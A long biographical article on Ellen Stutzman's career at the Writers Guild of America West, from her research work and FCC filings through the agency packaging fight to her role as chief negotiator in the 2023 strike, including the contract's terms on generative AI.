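# Ellen Stutzman's career at the Writers Guild of America West

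## What did Ellen Stutzman do in her research years at the Writers Guild?

Ellen Stutzman is the executive director of the Writers Guild of America West, the Los Angeles union of film and television writers. The elected board appoints the executive director, the guild's senior employee, to manage its staff and operations. Stutzman has held the post since November 2023. Earlier that year she became chief negotiator, leading the writers' side in contract talks, and she served in that role through a 148-day strike. Before that she spent roughly twelve years in research, first as an analyst and later as head of the department. Most of the public documents with her name on them from those years are about the problem of how few companies buy writers' work.

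### How the guild bargains

The guild and a separate union, the Writers Guild of America East, negotiate jointly with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (here the basic agreement), covers pay, writing credits, and health and pension contributions, and normally runs for three years. One contract was due to expire on May 1, 2023, the Los Angeles Times reported in *WGA chief negotiator David Young replaced due to illness* (2023). Its successor was due to expire on May 1, 2026.

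Writers and paid staff divide the work. Members elect the board, and the two guilds appoint a negotiating committee of writers to set and approve their bargaining positions. Members vote on the main demands before talks open and on the final deal. The staff do the research, conduct the talks and enforce the contract. Dalton (2023), in *As actors restart talks and writers return to work*, an Associated Press guide to that year's strikes, compares Hollywood's unions to cities in which an elected mayor sets the agenda and a city manager oversees operations. Stutzman has spent her whole career at the guild on the staff, which corresponds to the city manager in this comparison. The Writers Guild of America West announced in November 2025 that she would again be chief negotiator for the 2026 round.

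### From Cornell to the guild

Stutzman graduated in 2004 from Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations. She said in *Ellen Stutzman ’04, Chief Negotiator of WGA, Leads Hollywood Writers*, an article in the student newspaper The Cornell Daily Sun, that the school was "the reason I'm in the labor movement". She belonged to the Cornell Organization for Labor Action, a student group, and joined its campaign against Cintas, a laundry and uniform company, over overtime pay, discrimination and safety. Miller (2004), in *We gotta beat back the Cintas attack!*, reports that the protesters opposed renewing Cornell's purchasing agreement with the company and that at least one member of a local auto workers' union rallied with them. Stutzman later advised students to look for that kind of ally off campus.

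She also led chants against Taco Bell in support of the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, whose members picked the chain's tomatoes. Organizers of one rally in that campaign wanted Taco Bell and the grower, Six L's, to start talks with the pickers, The Cornell Daily Sun reported in *Weekend Rally Targets Taco Bell Practices* (2002).

After Cornell, Stutzman worked as a research analyst at SEIU-UHW, a health care workers' union, and in 2006 she moved to the guild. When the Writers Guild of America West announced her promotion in November 2023, it credited her with 18 years of service, which would put her arrival in 2005. But Stutzman gave the year as 2006 under penalty of perjury in a December 2020 court filing, *Declaration of Ellen Stutzman in Opposition to Preliminary Injunction Motions*, and Dalton gives the same year. The guild's figure fits 2006 if both 2006 and 2023 count as full years,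 so 2006 should stand.

Dalton's description of Stutzman as "also an attorney", for the Associated Press, is probably a mistake. In the declaration, where she set out her background for a federal judge, Stutzman listed a Master of Business Administration from the Anderson School at the University of California, Los Angeles, but no law degree. TheWrap's *WGA Exec Director David Young Goes on Medical Leave*, from February 2023, also mentions only Cornell and the business degree. The mistake may have arisen because, by 2020, she supervised the guild's legal services department, among others.

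### What a union researcher supplies

A union's researchers work out what employers can afford, what members earn and what a proposal would cost. To judge what employers can afford, they read company accounts for figures relevant to the contract. In its 2007 annual report, for example, the Writers Guild of America West found that residuals, the payments writers receive when a company reuses their work, were growing more slowly than studio revenues. Negotiators can use a gap like that as evidence that writers' share of revenue is shrinking.

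The union can track writers' earnings fairly easily because studios pay into the writers' health and pension funds in proportion to what they pay each writer. Stutzman, who was a trustee of both funds by 2020, explained in her declaration that companies then owed 11.5% of a writer's gross pay to the health fund and, in most cases, a further 10% to the pension plan, up to certain caps. The law allows contributions only on writing done under the basic agreement, so the fund records show what a person earned as a writer, by quarter and usually by project, and exclude any pay for producing or directing. The records are less detailed for some writer-producers under an "overall deal", an exclusive contract with one studio, because the studio may report that pay without tying it to any one show.

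With totals like these, the guild could estimate how much a demand would cost. Writers' earnings reached $931.4 million in 2009, according to a Variety report reposted as *It’s Not ALL Bleak* (2010). At that level, each additional percentage point of health contributions would cost the companies about $9.3 million a year, or somewhat less once the caps apply. According to the same report, the number of working writers was 4,328, down from 4,542 in 2006, so employment had not recovered from the 2007–08 strike, although earnings had.

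It is hard to say how much of this work Stutzman did as an analyst. The Los Angeles Times' profile *Ellen Stutzman* reports that colleagues revered her sharp intellect and her grasp of the issues facing members, but it was written just after a successful strike and gives no example from the early years. TheWrap is a little more specific and credits her with a key role in the three rounds of talks before 2023. But on a three-year cycle, those rounds go back only to 2014, when she was already running the department.

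### The 2007–08 strike

Stutzman joined a union that was trying to extend its contract to new kinds of work. The Writers Guild of America West recalled that "jurisdiction" (which jobs the basic agreement covers) dominated its agenda in 2006 and into 2007, with reality television, animation and web episodes all at issue. Then Apple announced that it would sell movie downloads through iTunes. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Contract Bulletins*, the news alarmed the union because more and more of writers' work was moving to the internet.

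Pay for this "new media" became the central issue of the 100-day strike that ran from November 5, 2007 to February 12, 2008. The Writers Guild of America West estimated that about 20% of the television episodes intended for that season would be delayed to the next or never made. The settlement gave writers a template for new media pay. David Young, then executive director, led the guild's side. Stutzman was a junior analyst with less than two years at the guild when the strike began, and none of the profiles of her mentions a role in it.

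In *DGA Commissions Research on New Media* (2009), Jay Roth, national executive director of the Directors Guild of America, said that long-term research on new media had served the directors very well in their own 2007–08 negotiations. The Directors Guild was paying an outside firm to keep that research current.

### Director of research

Title pages are the easiest way to date Stutzman's rise through the department. She was Director of Research and Public Policy by March 5, 2012, and still had that title in July 2014. She was Senior Director by July 17, 2017, and by 2018 she had left the department's top job to become assistant executive director.

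The March 2012 document, *Comments of the Writers Guild of America, West, Inc* (Stutzman, 2012), is a submission to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications. Stutzman's is the only name on it. She asked the Commission to keep its ban on mergers among ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC. Her main evidence was the guild's own count of who produced the four networks' fall primetime shows. The networks' affiliated studios made 20% of them in 1989 and 71% in 2011. Warner Bros., itself a media conglomerate, made almost half of the rest, which left 15% for everyone else. She blamed the change largely on the repeal of federal rules that had limited the networks' ownership of programs, and proposed a new cap of 50%.

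She also drew on members' accounts of the 2002 merger of the newsrooms at two Los Angeles stations, KCBS and KCAL. Newswriters there reported layoffs, story sharing, and programs that had gone from four writers and an editor to a single writer.

In *Reply Comments of the Writers Guild of America, West, Inc*, submitted later that year, Stutzman and Sokolski (2012) supported a legal definition of video distributor that did not depend on owning a network of wires. This change could bring online services under the same rules as cable. In September, Stutzman and Vargas (2012) commented on the Commission's inquiry into broadband deployment.

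In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26, 2014, she defended the broadcast networks she had accused of oligopoly two years earlier. The committee was considering the renewal of a satellite television law, and cable and satellite companies wanted Congress to weaken the rules under which they pay to carry broadcast stations. Stutzman (2014) opposed them in *Written Testimony of Ellen Stutzman*, arguing that four distributors controlled 67% of the market and needed no more leverage. Broadcast series ran longer, employed larger writing staffs and paid the highest initial fees and residuals, so the guild had a stake in the networks' income even while it objected to their hold on production.

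That same month, her department filed its opposition to the proposed merger of Comcast and Time Warner Cable. Stutzman, Blum-Smith and colleagues (2014) signed the filing, which was 90 pages long according to Cablefax's *Video Competition WGAW Opposes Comcast TWC Calls for New MVPD Definition*. Laura Blum-Smith, then one of three research analysts listed on the title page, later led the department, including during the 2023 strike.

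The most direct evidence on writers' own position comes from *Comments of the Writers Guild of America, West, Inc* (Stutzman and Vargas, July 2014). It reported that independent producers' share of television writing jobs fell from 89% in 1989 to 25% in 2013, and their share of writers' television pay fell from 88% to 14%. Mergers between studios and networks explain much of this, since a merger turns an independent employer into an affiliated one without eliminating jobs. The figures therefore measure the loss of separate buyers, which leaves writers less room to refuse a bad offer.

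### The net neutrality comments of 2017

The 2017 filing applied the same reasoning to the internet. Companies such as Comcast sell television packages and also carry the online video that competes with those packages. Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking, slowing or favoring lawful traffic. In 2015 the Commission adopted such rules and classified broadband as a telecommunications service, the legal category that allows it to prohibit discrimination. Two years later, under new leadership, it proposed to reclassify broadband as an "information service".

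Vargas and Stutzman (2017), in *Comments of the Writers Guild of America West, Inc*, argued that removing broadband's telecommunications classification would end net neutrality. A federal appeals court had already twice overturned the Federal Communications Commission's attempts to impose net neutrality without that classification, so, they argued, any promise to protect the open internet by other means would be unenforceable.

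They then gave reasons why providers would misuse their freedom. Comcast had blocked BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, in 2007. Four large providers had let Netflix's picture quality decline by refusing to provide enough connection capacity, and service improved only when Netflix agreed to pay. Customers often had no alternative, as the top four companies held 72% of the wired broadband market and about 51% of Americans had just one provider offering 25 megabits per second.

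The guild's main concern was who would be left to buy scripts. Independent companies made 5% of scripted primetime series on broadcast television in the 2014–15 season and 12% on cable and pay television. They made 49% of those online. The number of full-length online series under guild contracts had grown from 12 in 2013 to 68 in 2016, and almost 400 guild members had written for the 2016 series. Vargas and Stutzman predicted that without the rules, providers would favor their own services or charge rivals for priority, investment would fall, and online video would become like cable, where a few distributors had used their control of access to demand stakes in new channels. They expected writers to lose both buyers and creative freedom. Seven television writers contributed statements making the same case, but the filing does not estimate how many jobs or how much pay was at risk.

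The factual case is strongest on the providers' past conduct and the concentration of television, and weaker on the link between the rules and the boom in online series. Vargas and Stutzman rightly criticized the Commission for comparing providers' investment before and after 2015 without adjusting for other factors that might have changed it. Their own count of series has much the same defect, because the growth began before the 2015 order and Netflix, Amazon and Hulu had commercial reasons to spend on programs.

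It is unclear which parts of the filing were Stutzman's work. Vargas, a senior analyst, is named first, and Stutzman signed as the department's senior director. In any case, the position was the guild's, and more than 350 series creators and showrunners (the writers who run television series) had sent the Commission a letter taking the same side.

The Commission repealed the rules in December 2017. The guild then joined advocacy groups in a court brief to reinstate them, as TVWriter reported in *Writers Guild of America West Still Working for Net Neutrality*.

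## What part did she play in the 2017 contract talks and the campaign against the talent agencies?

Stutzman was still running the research department when the guild renegotiated the basic agreement in spring 2017, and there seems to be no public account of her role in those talks. Her part in the campaign against the talent agencies, from 2018 to 2021, is only slightly better documented. She supervised the department that dealt with agencies and gave evidence in the court case, but others led the negotiations.

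### The 2017 contract

The main pay problem in 2017 was the short television season. Chris Keyser, one of three writers who chaired the negotiating committee, explained it on the screenwriting podcast *Scriptnotes, Ep 310* (August and Mazin, 2017). A traditional broadcast season had about 22 episodes and took about 44 weeks to write, so a fee per episode paid for roughly two weeks' work. By 2017 about two-thirds of shows had shorter seasons, often of eight to twelve episodes, but studios could keep writers just as long. A writer paid for eight episodes over 44 weeks would earn one fee every five and a half weeks.

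The other dispute was over the health plan. It could cover its current costs, but medical bills were projected to reduce its reserves, and the companies wanted cutbacks. Members voted to authorize a strike. Keyser later told August (2023), in *Scriptnotes, Episode 614*, that this was the first time members had given the committee the power to call a strike at the deadline, rather than voting to walk out. The contract was due to expire on May 1, and a deal was announced on May 2.

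Under the deal, the companies' health contributions rose from 9.5% of covered pay to 11.5% in the third year, the rate Stutzman later described in court. Keyser conceded that much of the money came out of the increase in minimum pay that writers would otherwise have expected. On short seasons, each episode fee now covered 2.4 weeks of work, so a writer on a ten-episode show would earn extra after 24 weeks. The rule excluded writers earning more than $350,000 a season in episode fees, and seasons of more than 12 episodes on broadcast or 14 on cable and streaming. It did not take effect until May 2018.

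Keyser describes the staff's part in preparing for the talks. They did research, including surveys, and brought the three chairs a list of issues they thought the guild should raise. The chairs objected that it was too long. As head of research, Stutzman presumably helped with that list, but Keyser does not say who drew it up. TheWrap mentions her key role in earlier rounds but gives no details.

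### Assistant executive director

By 2018 Stutzman was assistant executive director, in charge of the agency, contracts, legal, and research and public policy departments, according to the Los Angeles Times. The agency department mattered most over the next three years. Under labor law the guild is the writers' exclusive bargaining representative, so talent agencies may represent its members for writing work only with its permission. The terms of that permission dated from 1976. In 1975 the guilds had tried to ban packaging fees and ended up in litigation with the William Morris Agency, according to the *Declaration of David J. Young in Opposition to Preliminary Injunction Motions* (2020). The settlement let agencies keep collecting the fees, while the guilds formally reserved their objections.

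### Commissions and packaging fees

An agent traditionally takes 10% of what a client earns. In a package, the agency supplies several of a show's key people, such as the writer, the director and an actor, and waives their commissions. The studio instead pays the agency a percentage on the show for as long as it runs, even after the client leaves (Reilly, 2019, *The Hollywood Writer-Agent Battle Continues With Lawsuits and a New Deal Offer*).

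Suppose a writer earns $20,000 an episode for ten episodes, or $200,000. An agent on a 10% commission gets $20,000. If the agent negotiates a 20% raise, the writer makes another $40,000 and the agent another $4,000. If the agency has instead packaged the show for 3% of a budget of $3 million an episode (both figures are only for illustration), it collects $900,000 for the season whether or not the writer gets the raise. If the agency also has a share of the profits, the raise could even reduce its income, because writers' pay is an expense of the show.

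Agency-owned studios created a different conflict, because an agent might be negotiating a writer's pay with a sister company. The parent of William Morris Endeavor (WME) owned all of the production company Endeavor Content, and Creative Artists Agency (CAA) owned most of another, wiip. Young described a client of a major agency who told her agent about a book she wanted to develop. About a year later, she learned from a studio executive that the agency's production company had brought the book to the studio without her.

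The agencies replied that packaging saved writers money. In March 2019, Karen Stuart, who headed their trade body, the Association of Talent Agents, presented a consultants' report to the guild. According to the report, writers would have paid $49 million in commissions in the 2017–18 television season without packaging (Stuart, 2019, *Opening Remarks by Karen Stuart*). Stuart said three years of such commissions would wipe out the $130 million in wage gains from the 2017 contract.

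Her comparison holds only if writers would have been paid the same without packaging, which was the point in dispute. In the example above, the writer on the packaged show keeps the full $200,000, while a writer who pays commission has to earn about $222,000 to keep as much. So packaging leaves writers worse off only if it holds their pay down by more than 10%. The guild had data showing that pay above the contract minimums was falling while company profits rose, but Young himself named shorter seasons and longer working periods as other reasons for writers' falling incomes. Packaging was also decades old, so it doesn't easily explain a recent decline, although Young said some agencies had come to rely on it more. It is much harder to measure how much the conflict of interest cost writers than to show that it existed.

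Stuart argued that as the big media companies merged, the agencies' studios gave writers another place to sell their work. This must have sounded familiar to Stutzman, who had spent years telling regulators that writers had too few buyers. The guild replied that an agent should not also be the buyer of a client's work.

### The campaign, 2018–2021

Young traced the campaign to mid-2014, when a group of writers and guild executives began discussing the pay data. The 2017 contract talks delayed it, partly because the guild did not want to renegotiate both agreements at once. On April 6, 2018, Young gave the agencies the required twelve months' notice that the 1976 agreement would end.

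Formal talks began in February 2019. The guild wanted to ban packaging fees and agency ownership of production companies, and to have agencies hand over writers' contracts and pay information. The agencies offered to disclose the terms of packages, to let writers decide whether to work on packaged shows, and to put part of their profit share into funds for writers. They would keep their studios, but under separate management and with the client's informed consent before any submission. The Association of Talent Agents' *Summary of Proposals In Key Areas By WGA And ATA* (2019) lists these offers. Under them, writers would have learned more about the agencies' conflicts of interest, but the conflicts would have remained.

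On March 31, 2019, 95.3% of voting members authorized the guilds to impose their own code of conduct if the talks failed. The code took effect on April 13, and the largest agencies refused to sign it. Nine days later the guild delivered termination letters from more than 7,000 writers, according to the two guilds' joint WGA timeline.

The guilds and several writers had meanwhile sued the four biggest agencies: WME, CAA, United Talent Agency (UTA) and ICM Partners. They argued that packaging fees breached agents' duty to their clients and amounted to kickbacks from employers. WME, UTA and CAA sued in turn, alleging an illegal boycott. UTA called the campaign a "power grab". In a speech that Young helped write, the guild's president, David Goodman, told members it was a necessary and fair "power grab".

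Some writers wanted a quicker compromise. In the September 2019 election, the screenwriter Phyllis Nagy challenged Goodman and criticized the lack of progress. Goodman won by 4,395 votes to 1,282 (Los Angeles Times, *WGA West President David Goodman easily reelected*, 2019).

In June 2019 the guild stopped negotiating with the trade association and turned to the agencies one at a time. Young reasoned that the agencies' interests differed because some depended heavily on packaging, others hardly at all, and only a few had studios. Smaller and mid-sized agencies signed first, followed by UTA in July 2020 and ICM in August.

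The guild made concessions. It let agencies keep making new packages until June 30, 2022, and left existing ones alone. It also gave up its complete ban on agencies owning production companies and accepted a non-controlling stake of up to 20%. Young called this the most contentious part of the UTA deal, since many members believed an agency should own no part of a company that employs writers.

WME and CAA held out longest because signing would require them to sell most of their production businesses. In September 2020 CAA offered to sign if it could sell "as soon as commercially practicable". Young thought the phrase too vague to enforce once CAA had its writers back. In November both agencies asked a federal judge to let them represent writers while the lawsuits continued. CAA settled on December 16, agreeing to penalties if it failed to comply. The judge denied WME's request two weeks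 later, ruling that federal labor law protected the boycott, according to Law360's *William Morris Endeavor Entertainment, LLC v. Writers Guild of America, West, Inc*. WME signed on February 5, 2021.

Both sides dropped their claims as part of the settlements, so no court decided whether packaging fees were legal. But the guild got most of what it had asked for. The agencies that signed could not make new packages of guild-covered shows after June 2022 and had to share information about writers' employment. By April 2024 the agency department was doing customized deal research for writers, according to the guild's magazine, Written By. Meredith Stiehm, the guild's president in 2023, said the campaign had transformed writers' financial lives, but she gave no figures.

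### What Stutzman did in the campaign

Two often-repeated phrases describe Stutzman's part in this as large. The guild's board wrote in November 2023 that she had played a "key strategic role", the Los Angeles Times reported, and Dalton wrote in an Associated Press article that she had played a "key role". Neither gives an example. Both date from autumn 2023, when she had just led a successful strike and the board was explaining why it had promoted her.

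The best evidence of her specific work is the sworn declaration she made in December 2020 as part of the guild's response to CAA and WME's request to the judge. Stutzman had guild staff pull records of certain members' writing credits and their earnings from writing on each project since the start of 2018. The public copy leaves out the results. Since the pay records cover only writing, and only people who write can receive a writing credit, the data were probably meant to show that the showrunners and writer-producers in the case were working as writers, which would make the boycott a labor dispute that antitrust law doesn't cover. This was useful, technical evidence of the kind she had worked with for years, but it came near the end of the campaign and shows little about strategy.

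Young was the chief negotiator, but he needed a committee of writers to approve strategic decisions. He swore that he attended all 13 sessions with the trade association in 2019. He missed two video meetings with WME in August and September 2020, where Goodman, Keyser and Stiehm represented the guild along with "senior WGAW executives". Stutzman oversaw the agency department and may well have been one of these executives, but Young does not name them.

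The writers who worked on the campaign mostly credit people other than Stutzman. In the Writers Guild of America West's announcement of Stutzman's promotion, Stiehm, a former co-chair of the agency committee, called the campaign Young's most notable victory. Her praise for Stutzman was about the 2023 strike. Keyser, another co-chair, told August that Goodman had been "remarkable in that struggle" and also thanked the committee. Stutzman has also credited others. In WGA West's *WGA Negotiating Committee Co-Chairs Chris Keyser and David Goodman*, which announced an award to the two men, she called them leaders of every important guild campaign of the past decade, including the agency conflicts.

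The only support for the board's description is the board's own word. The description could still be true, since staff usually work on strategy in private and the board was in a position to know.

### The campaign as a rehearsal for 2023

Dalton also wrote that the agency fight was in some ways a "dress rehearsal" for the 2023 strike. This is largely right for the members. August, who sat on the guild's board and the agency committee, recalled that the guild had rebuilt its network of captains, the volunteers who pass information between leaders and members, from what was left of the 2007–08 strike. The agency campaign was the network's first real test. Members also organized events and new ways of finding work without waiting for instructions. Keyser said the guild learned it could survive open disagreement, including from powerful showrunners. Several of the same people were in charge four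 years later, with Stiehm as president and Keyser and Goodman as chairs of the negotiating committee.

The agency campaign was limited practice for a strike, though. Writers gave up their agents but kept working, so the campaign could last almost two years without the lost income that puts pressure on strikers. The guild also won by signing agencies separately, whereas the studios bargain together through the AMPTP.

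August remembered members hearing during the 2017 talks that they should vote to authorize a strike because that would prevent one. Keyser agreed that the guild had pushed that message too far, and in 2023 its leaders told members to vote yes only if they were prepared to walk out.

The comparison is even weaker for Stutzman herself. The campaign gave her experience with a long public fight and with the guild's legal and contract work, but Young led the bargaining.

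## How did she become chief negotiator in 2023, and how did she bargain?

The WGA, as the two guilds jointly call themselves, had already announced that Young would lead the 2023 talks too, alongside a 24-writer negotiating committee chaired by Keyser and Goodman. On February 28, 2023, the guilds told members that Young was going on medical leave and that Stutzman would replace him. The call surprised her, The Cornell Daily Sun reported. Talks were due to open on March 20, so she had 20 days to prepare, not the two weeks reported in an Associated Press article carried by News 12.

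The guilds' memo included little about her qualifications. In it, the guilds told members that she had "earned the confidence and full support" of their governing bodies and the committee. The only experience it mentioned was that of her staff, who had spent decades negotiating and enforcing the contract and organizing members, according to the Los Angeles Times. TheWrap's own summary of her career covered her years in research, the departments she ran and her part in earlier negotiations. TheWrap also noted that Young had led every round of talks with the AMPTP since 2007.

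### A long list of demands

The agenda was nearly complete when Stutzman was appointed. Almost 7,000 members had answered a survey, the committee had spent at least a month choosing among possible demands, and members were voting on the main ones that week. Keyser presented the case at member meetings. In his script, *Member Rap 22.0* (2023), he hands over to Stutzman to explain the state of the business and what the employers could afford. She had done that kind of work for years, though usually for regulators.

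Keyser told August that Stutzman sometimes got a standing ovation just for reading out the proposals. She was also one of the people who told him when his drafts went too far. August recalled that members loved her deadpan humor, and that she became "a superstar" around the strike's first big meeting.

The demands covered film, television drama and comedy, talk and game shows, and streaming. Keyser thought the long list was risky, because the companies could concede items one by one until members no longer wanted to strike over the rest. He added that Stutzman would say "risky" was the wrong word.

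Doha Debates' *Top negotiator for Hollywood writers traces steps that led to a deal* (2023), a podcast episode made with the magazine Foreign Policy, was her most extensive interview up to then, according to its producers. She also described her method to The Cornell Daily Sun. She kept the most important proposals on the table, whatever else the companies conceded. The companies least wanted to accept these proposals, so they offered other things first, hoping that would be enough. The guild accepted those offers and kept asking for the rest.

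The companies' offers fit her description. Her two examples of smaller concessions were script fees for staff writers (the lowest-ranking writers on a show) and an option to move part of the pay increases into the health or pension fund. Both are among the tentative agreements the WGA (2023) listed on May 1, before the strike began. According to the same list, the companies had refused even to make a counteroffer on minimum staffing or residuals tied to a show's streaming audience.

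### The strike and the August offer

After six weeks of talks, the committee unanimously rejected the AMPTP's last offer on May 1, and the strike began the next day. Members had already authorized it with a 97.85% vote, according to a message to them that Stutzman signed with the committee (WGA, 2023). The guild estimated that its demands were worth $429 million a year to writers and the companies' offer $86 million. In *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), the AMPTP disputed part of this estimate, valuing its offer on minimum pay alone at nearly $97 million a year, compared with the guild's figure of about $41 million.

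The two sides did not meet again until August 4. Stutzman told Deadline (2023) that the companies were following their usual strategy of settling with another union first and then presenting the same terms to the writers. The Directors Guild settled in early June. But the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, walked out on July 14, and writers and actors were on strike together for the first time since 1960. Stutzman said the companies had not expected this.

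On August 11 the AMPTP made its first offer since the strike began. According to the AMPTP (2023), the offer included raises in minimum pay of 5%, 4% and 3.5% over three years, a guaranteed second draft for some screenwriters, and confidential reports on streaming audiences. The guild countered on August 15. A week later, its negotiators met the AMPTP's president, Carol Lombardini, and four studio heads: Bob Iger of Disney, Donna Langley of NBCUniversal, Ted Sarandos of Netflix and David Zaslav of Warner Bros. Discovery. The negotiating committee told members in the WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) that it had sat through "a lecture" on how good the offer was. The AMPTP published its terms twenty minutes after the meeting.

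In WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023), the committee explained why it had refused the companies' offer. The offer guaranteed a second draft only to the first writers of original screenplays. It gave the guild viewing figures but no payment to writers based on them. Several of the pay terms came from the directors' deal, which supports what Stutzman said about the companies' strategy. The committee also told members it would not "pick and choose" among the threats to their profession, so the method Stutzman described was the committee's policy as well as her own.

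In the last weeks of the strike, between this offer and the final contract, the writers gained mostly on the proposals the companies had resisted longest. The second-draft guarantee now covered adaptations, for example, and writers of streaming hits would get a bonus. If at least 20% of a service's American subscribers watched a show in its first 90 days, its writers would receive an extra 50% of their fixed residual. For a one-hour episode on the largest services, this came to $16,415, according to the WGA's summary of the contract. The general raises and the new minimum weekly rates for writer-producers did not change. Nor did the foreign streaming residual for a one-hour episode on the largest services, which rose to $32,830 over three years in both the offer and the contract.

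### Five days in September

Keyser, not Stutzman, made the calls that restarted the talks. He spoke to Iger for more than an hour on September 10 and to Zaslav three nights later, and they agreed to stop arguing over whose turn it was to make an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *False starts, secret talks* (2023). On September 20, the four studio heads brought a new proposal to the AMPTP's offices that included a version of the streaming bonus.

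The talks nearly broke down the next evening. Studio insiders told TheWrap that the guild's negotiators returned from a private discussion with a list of new items, and that all four studio heads left the room. In TheWrap's *5 Days to End the Strike*, insiders said the issue was protection for writers who wanted to keep picketing until the actors had a deal. Michele Mulroney, the guild's vice president, said the AMPTP had long known about the issue and that it was new only to the studio heads. After they left, Stutzman settled the matter with Lombardini, and the two agreed to resume talks on Friday.

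Stutzman gave a calmer version, telling Deadline that there had been no deal on Thursday and that nothing "was blown up". She may be right about the deal, but her account leaves out the walkout. The Los Angeles Times reports a similar dispute on Friday, so the day is also uncertain.

The guild gave up some demands at the end, including minimum weekly pay for writers working through postproduction, when a show is edited and finished. Adam Conover, a committee member, told TheWrap that this was a tough loss. He said that when the television writers on the committee saw they would not get it, they chose to use their remaining leverage for screenwriters and for writers of talk, comedy and game shows.

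The two sides announced a deal on September 24. The strike ended three days later, after 148 days, and members ratified the contract on October 9 with 99% in favor. NPR's *Hollywood writers return to work, after a nearly five month strike* (2023) reported that the guild valued the contract at $233 million. If that figure is annual, like the guild's earlier estimates, the guild reduced its opening demands by $196 million and the companies raised their May offer by $147 million.

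Stutzman told the Los Angeles Times that she had handled the stress well by remembering what members had asked for. She attributed the result mainly to the writers' willingness to stay out, and called the actors' strike a big boost. It is hard to judge her method separately from the actors' strike. Refusing to drop the hardest demands works only if members can hold out longer than the companies, and by September the companies had neither writers nor actors.

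### The report that Young was still in charge

On the last weekend of the talks, TheWrap reported a claim, in *WGA West’s Ex-Chief Negotiator David Young Is Behind-the-Scenes Force*, that Young had been directing them all along. The claim came from an anonymous text in a WhatsApp group of about 500 showrunners. According to the text, the committee ran everything past Young, and the two sides had agreed on a deal on Thursday night until he told the guild's team to go back and demand two more points. The guild's full reply was "This is not true."

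Mulroney later told TheWrap that nobody had contacted Young during the negotiations, and called the suggestion that Stutzman had not finished the deal herself "incredibly irritating".

The evidence for the claim is very weak. TheWrap's headline attributed it to showrunners, but Kiefer (2023), who first reported the text for The Ankler, wrote that several writers had received it from their agents. Agents had little reason to like Young after the agency campaign, and people on the studio side had been telling them about the talks. The text also named a Hollywood Reporter journalist as having the story, but she said she had not made a single call about it. It was right that a deal was close, but plenty of people in Hollywood already knew that. The guild had its own reasons to deny the story, since it would have undermined Stutzman, but no named person has supported it.

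### Minimum staffing

The fight over writers' rooms, the groups of writers who plan and write a series together, shows how far a demand moved. Until 2023 the basic agreement set no minimum size for a room. The guild wanted at least six writers in any room that a studio opened before ordering a series. After the order, it wanted one writer per episode for the first six episodes, then one more for every two after that, up to twelve writers.

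The AMPTP called this a "hiring quota" and objected that some shows have only one writer. In August it offered to let the showrunner choose at least two writers to work in the room for 20 weeks, or for as long as the room lasted if that was shorter. This left the decision to the showrunner, so a show could still have no other writers. The committee called the companies' staffing terms "toothless". The final contract set actual minimums:

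| Type of room | Guild's opening demand | Final minimum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before a series order | 6 writers | 3 writers |
| 6 episodes | 6 writers | 3 writers |
| 10 episodes | 8 writers | 5 writers |
| 12 episodes | 9 writers | 5 writers |
| 22 episodes | 12 writers | 6 writers |

The minimum for writers' rooms before a series order applies only once a studio has brought three writers together. The contract also exempts series in which one writer writes every episode, which addresses the AMPTP's objection.

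In an NPR interview, WYSO's *Chief WGA negotiator weighs in on tentative union deal* (2023), the host asked Stutzman whether she was happy to have gone from six writers to three. Stutzman replied that the guild had always expected to negotiate down from its opening numbers, and that the most common writers' rooms would have at least five. Keyser's account supports this. He told August that he had discussed the problem with her during the strike, because the guild had published its opening numbers and then spent two months explaining to members that it would not get them. The guild got between half and five-eighths of the numbers it asked for in these examples, but it got the companies to accept a minimum, which they had refused to discuss in May.

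### Artificial intelligence

AI was a minor item when the committee drew up its list. August remembered it as a "tiny little footnote". The guild was worried about generative AI, software that produces text or other material after training on existing works. It made three demands:

- AI could not write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for what writers produce.
- Companies could not use AI output as "source material", the existing work on which a script is based.
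- Nobody could use scripts written under the basic agreement to train AI.

The AMPTP rejected all three and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology.

The first two demands were about pay and credit. Warren Leight, a former showrunner of *Law & Order: SVU*, explained that a studio could have AI produce a garbled first draft and then hire a writer for the second, which pays less. The third demand was about imitation. August worried that a studio could feed AI every screenplay by Nora Ephron, who wrote *When Harry Met Sally*, and get back a new comedy that sounded like hers. Stutzman said in the same Reuters report, which TechCentral republished in May 2023, that some members called AI "plagiarism machines." She called the guild's proposal a reasonable way to keep companies from replacing writers.

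The AMPTP argued that the demands were premature and partly unnecessary. It said writers wanted to use AI themselves without any change to their credits, which was complicated because AI material can't be copyrighted. It added that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI could not receive a writing credit. That was a fair point about crediting AI, but it did not address Leight's example, in which a person gets the credit and is paid less.

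John Rogers, a guild board member who had studied AI since the year before, was concerned about more than pay. He told LAist that AI output was not creative work.

Keyser and August thought the companies had made a mistake by refusing to negotiate on AI in May, because it made members more afraid of what they were planning. By August 11 the companies had conceded most of the first two demands. The final terms, as set out in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, are:

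- **Authorship:** AI is not a writer, and nothing it writes counts as literary material.
- **Pay:** A writer who is given an AI-generated screenplay to revise is paid as its first writer, not at the lower rate for a rewrite.
- **Credit:** AI output does not count as source material, so it cannot reduce a writer's credit.
- **Disclosure:** A company must tell writers if material it gives them was generated by AI or includes AI-generated material.
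- **Use by writers:** Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require them to.
- **Training:** The guild reserves the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids using writers' work to train AI.

August said the disclosure rule was not among the guild's initial proposals, so on this point the guild got more than it first asked for. It got much less on AI training, which the contract does not ban. The contract only preserves the guild's right to object. The companies also agreed to hold meetings about their use of AI, much as they had offered in May.

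Stutzman told NPR that under the deal AI would not replace writers, could not rewrite them, and would not affect their credits or pay. She said it could only be "some sort of research material" for a writer. She was right about credit and pay. Her promise that AI would not replace writers went further than the contract, which makes it less profitable for a studio to use AI in place of a writer but doesn't guarantee anyone a job.

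Stutzman did not mention AI training until the host asked whether the deal protected screenwriters from companies like OpenAI, which a group of authors was suing for training ChatGPT on their books. She answered that in film and television "the companies own the copyright". She said this put writers and studios on the same side, and that the guild would pursue the matter as a public policy issue.

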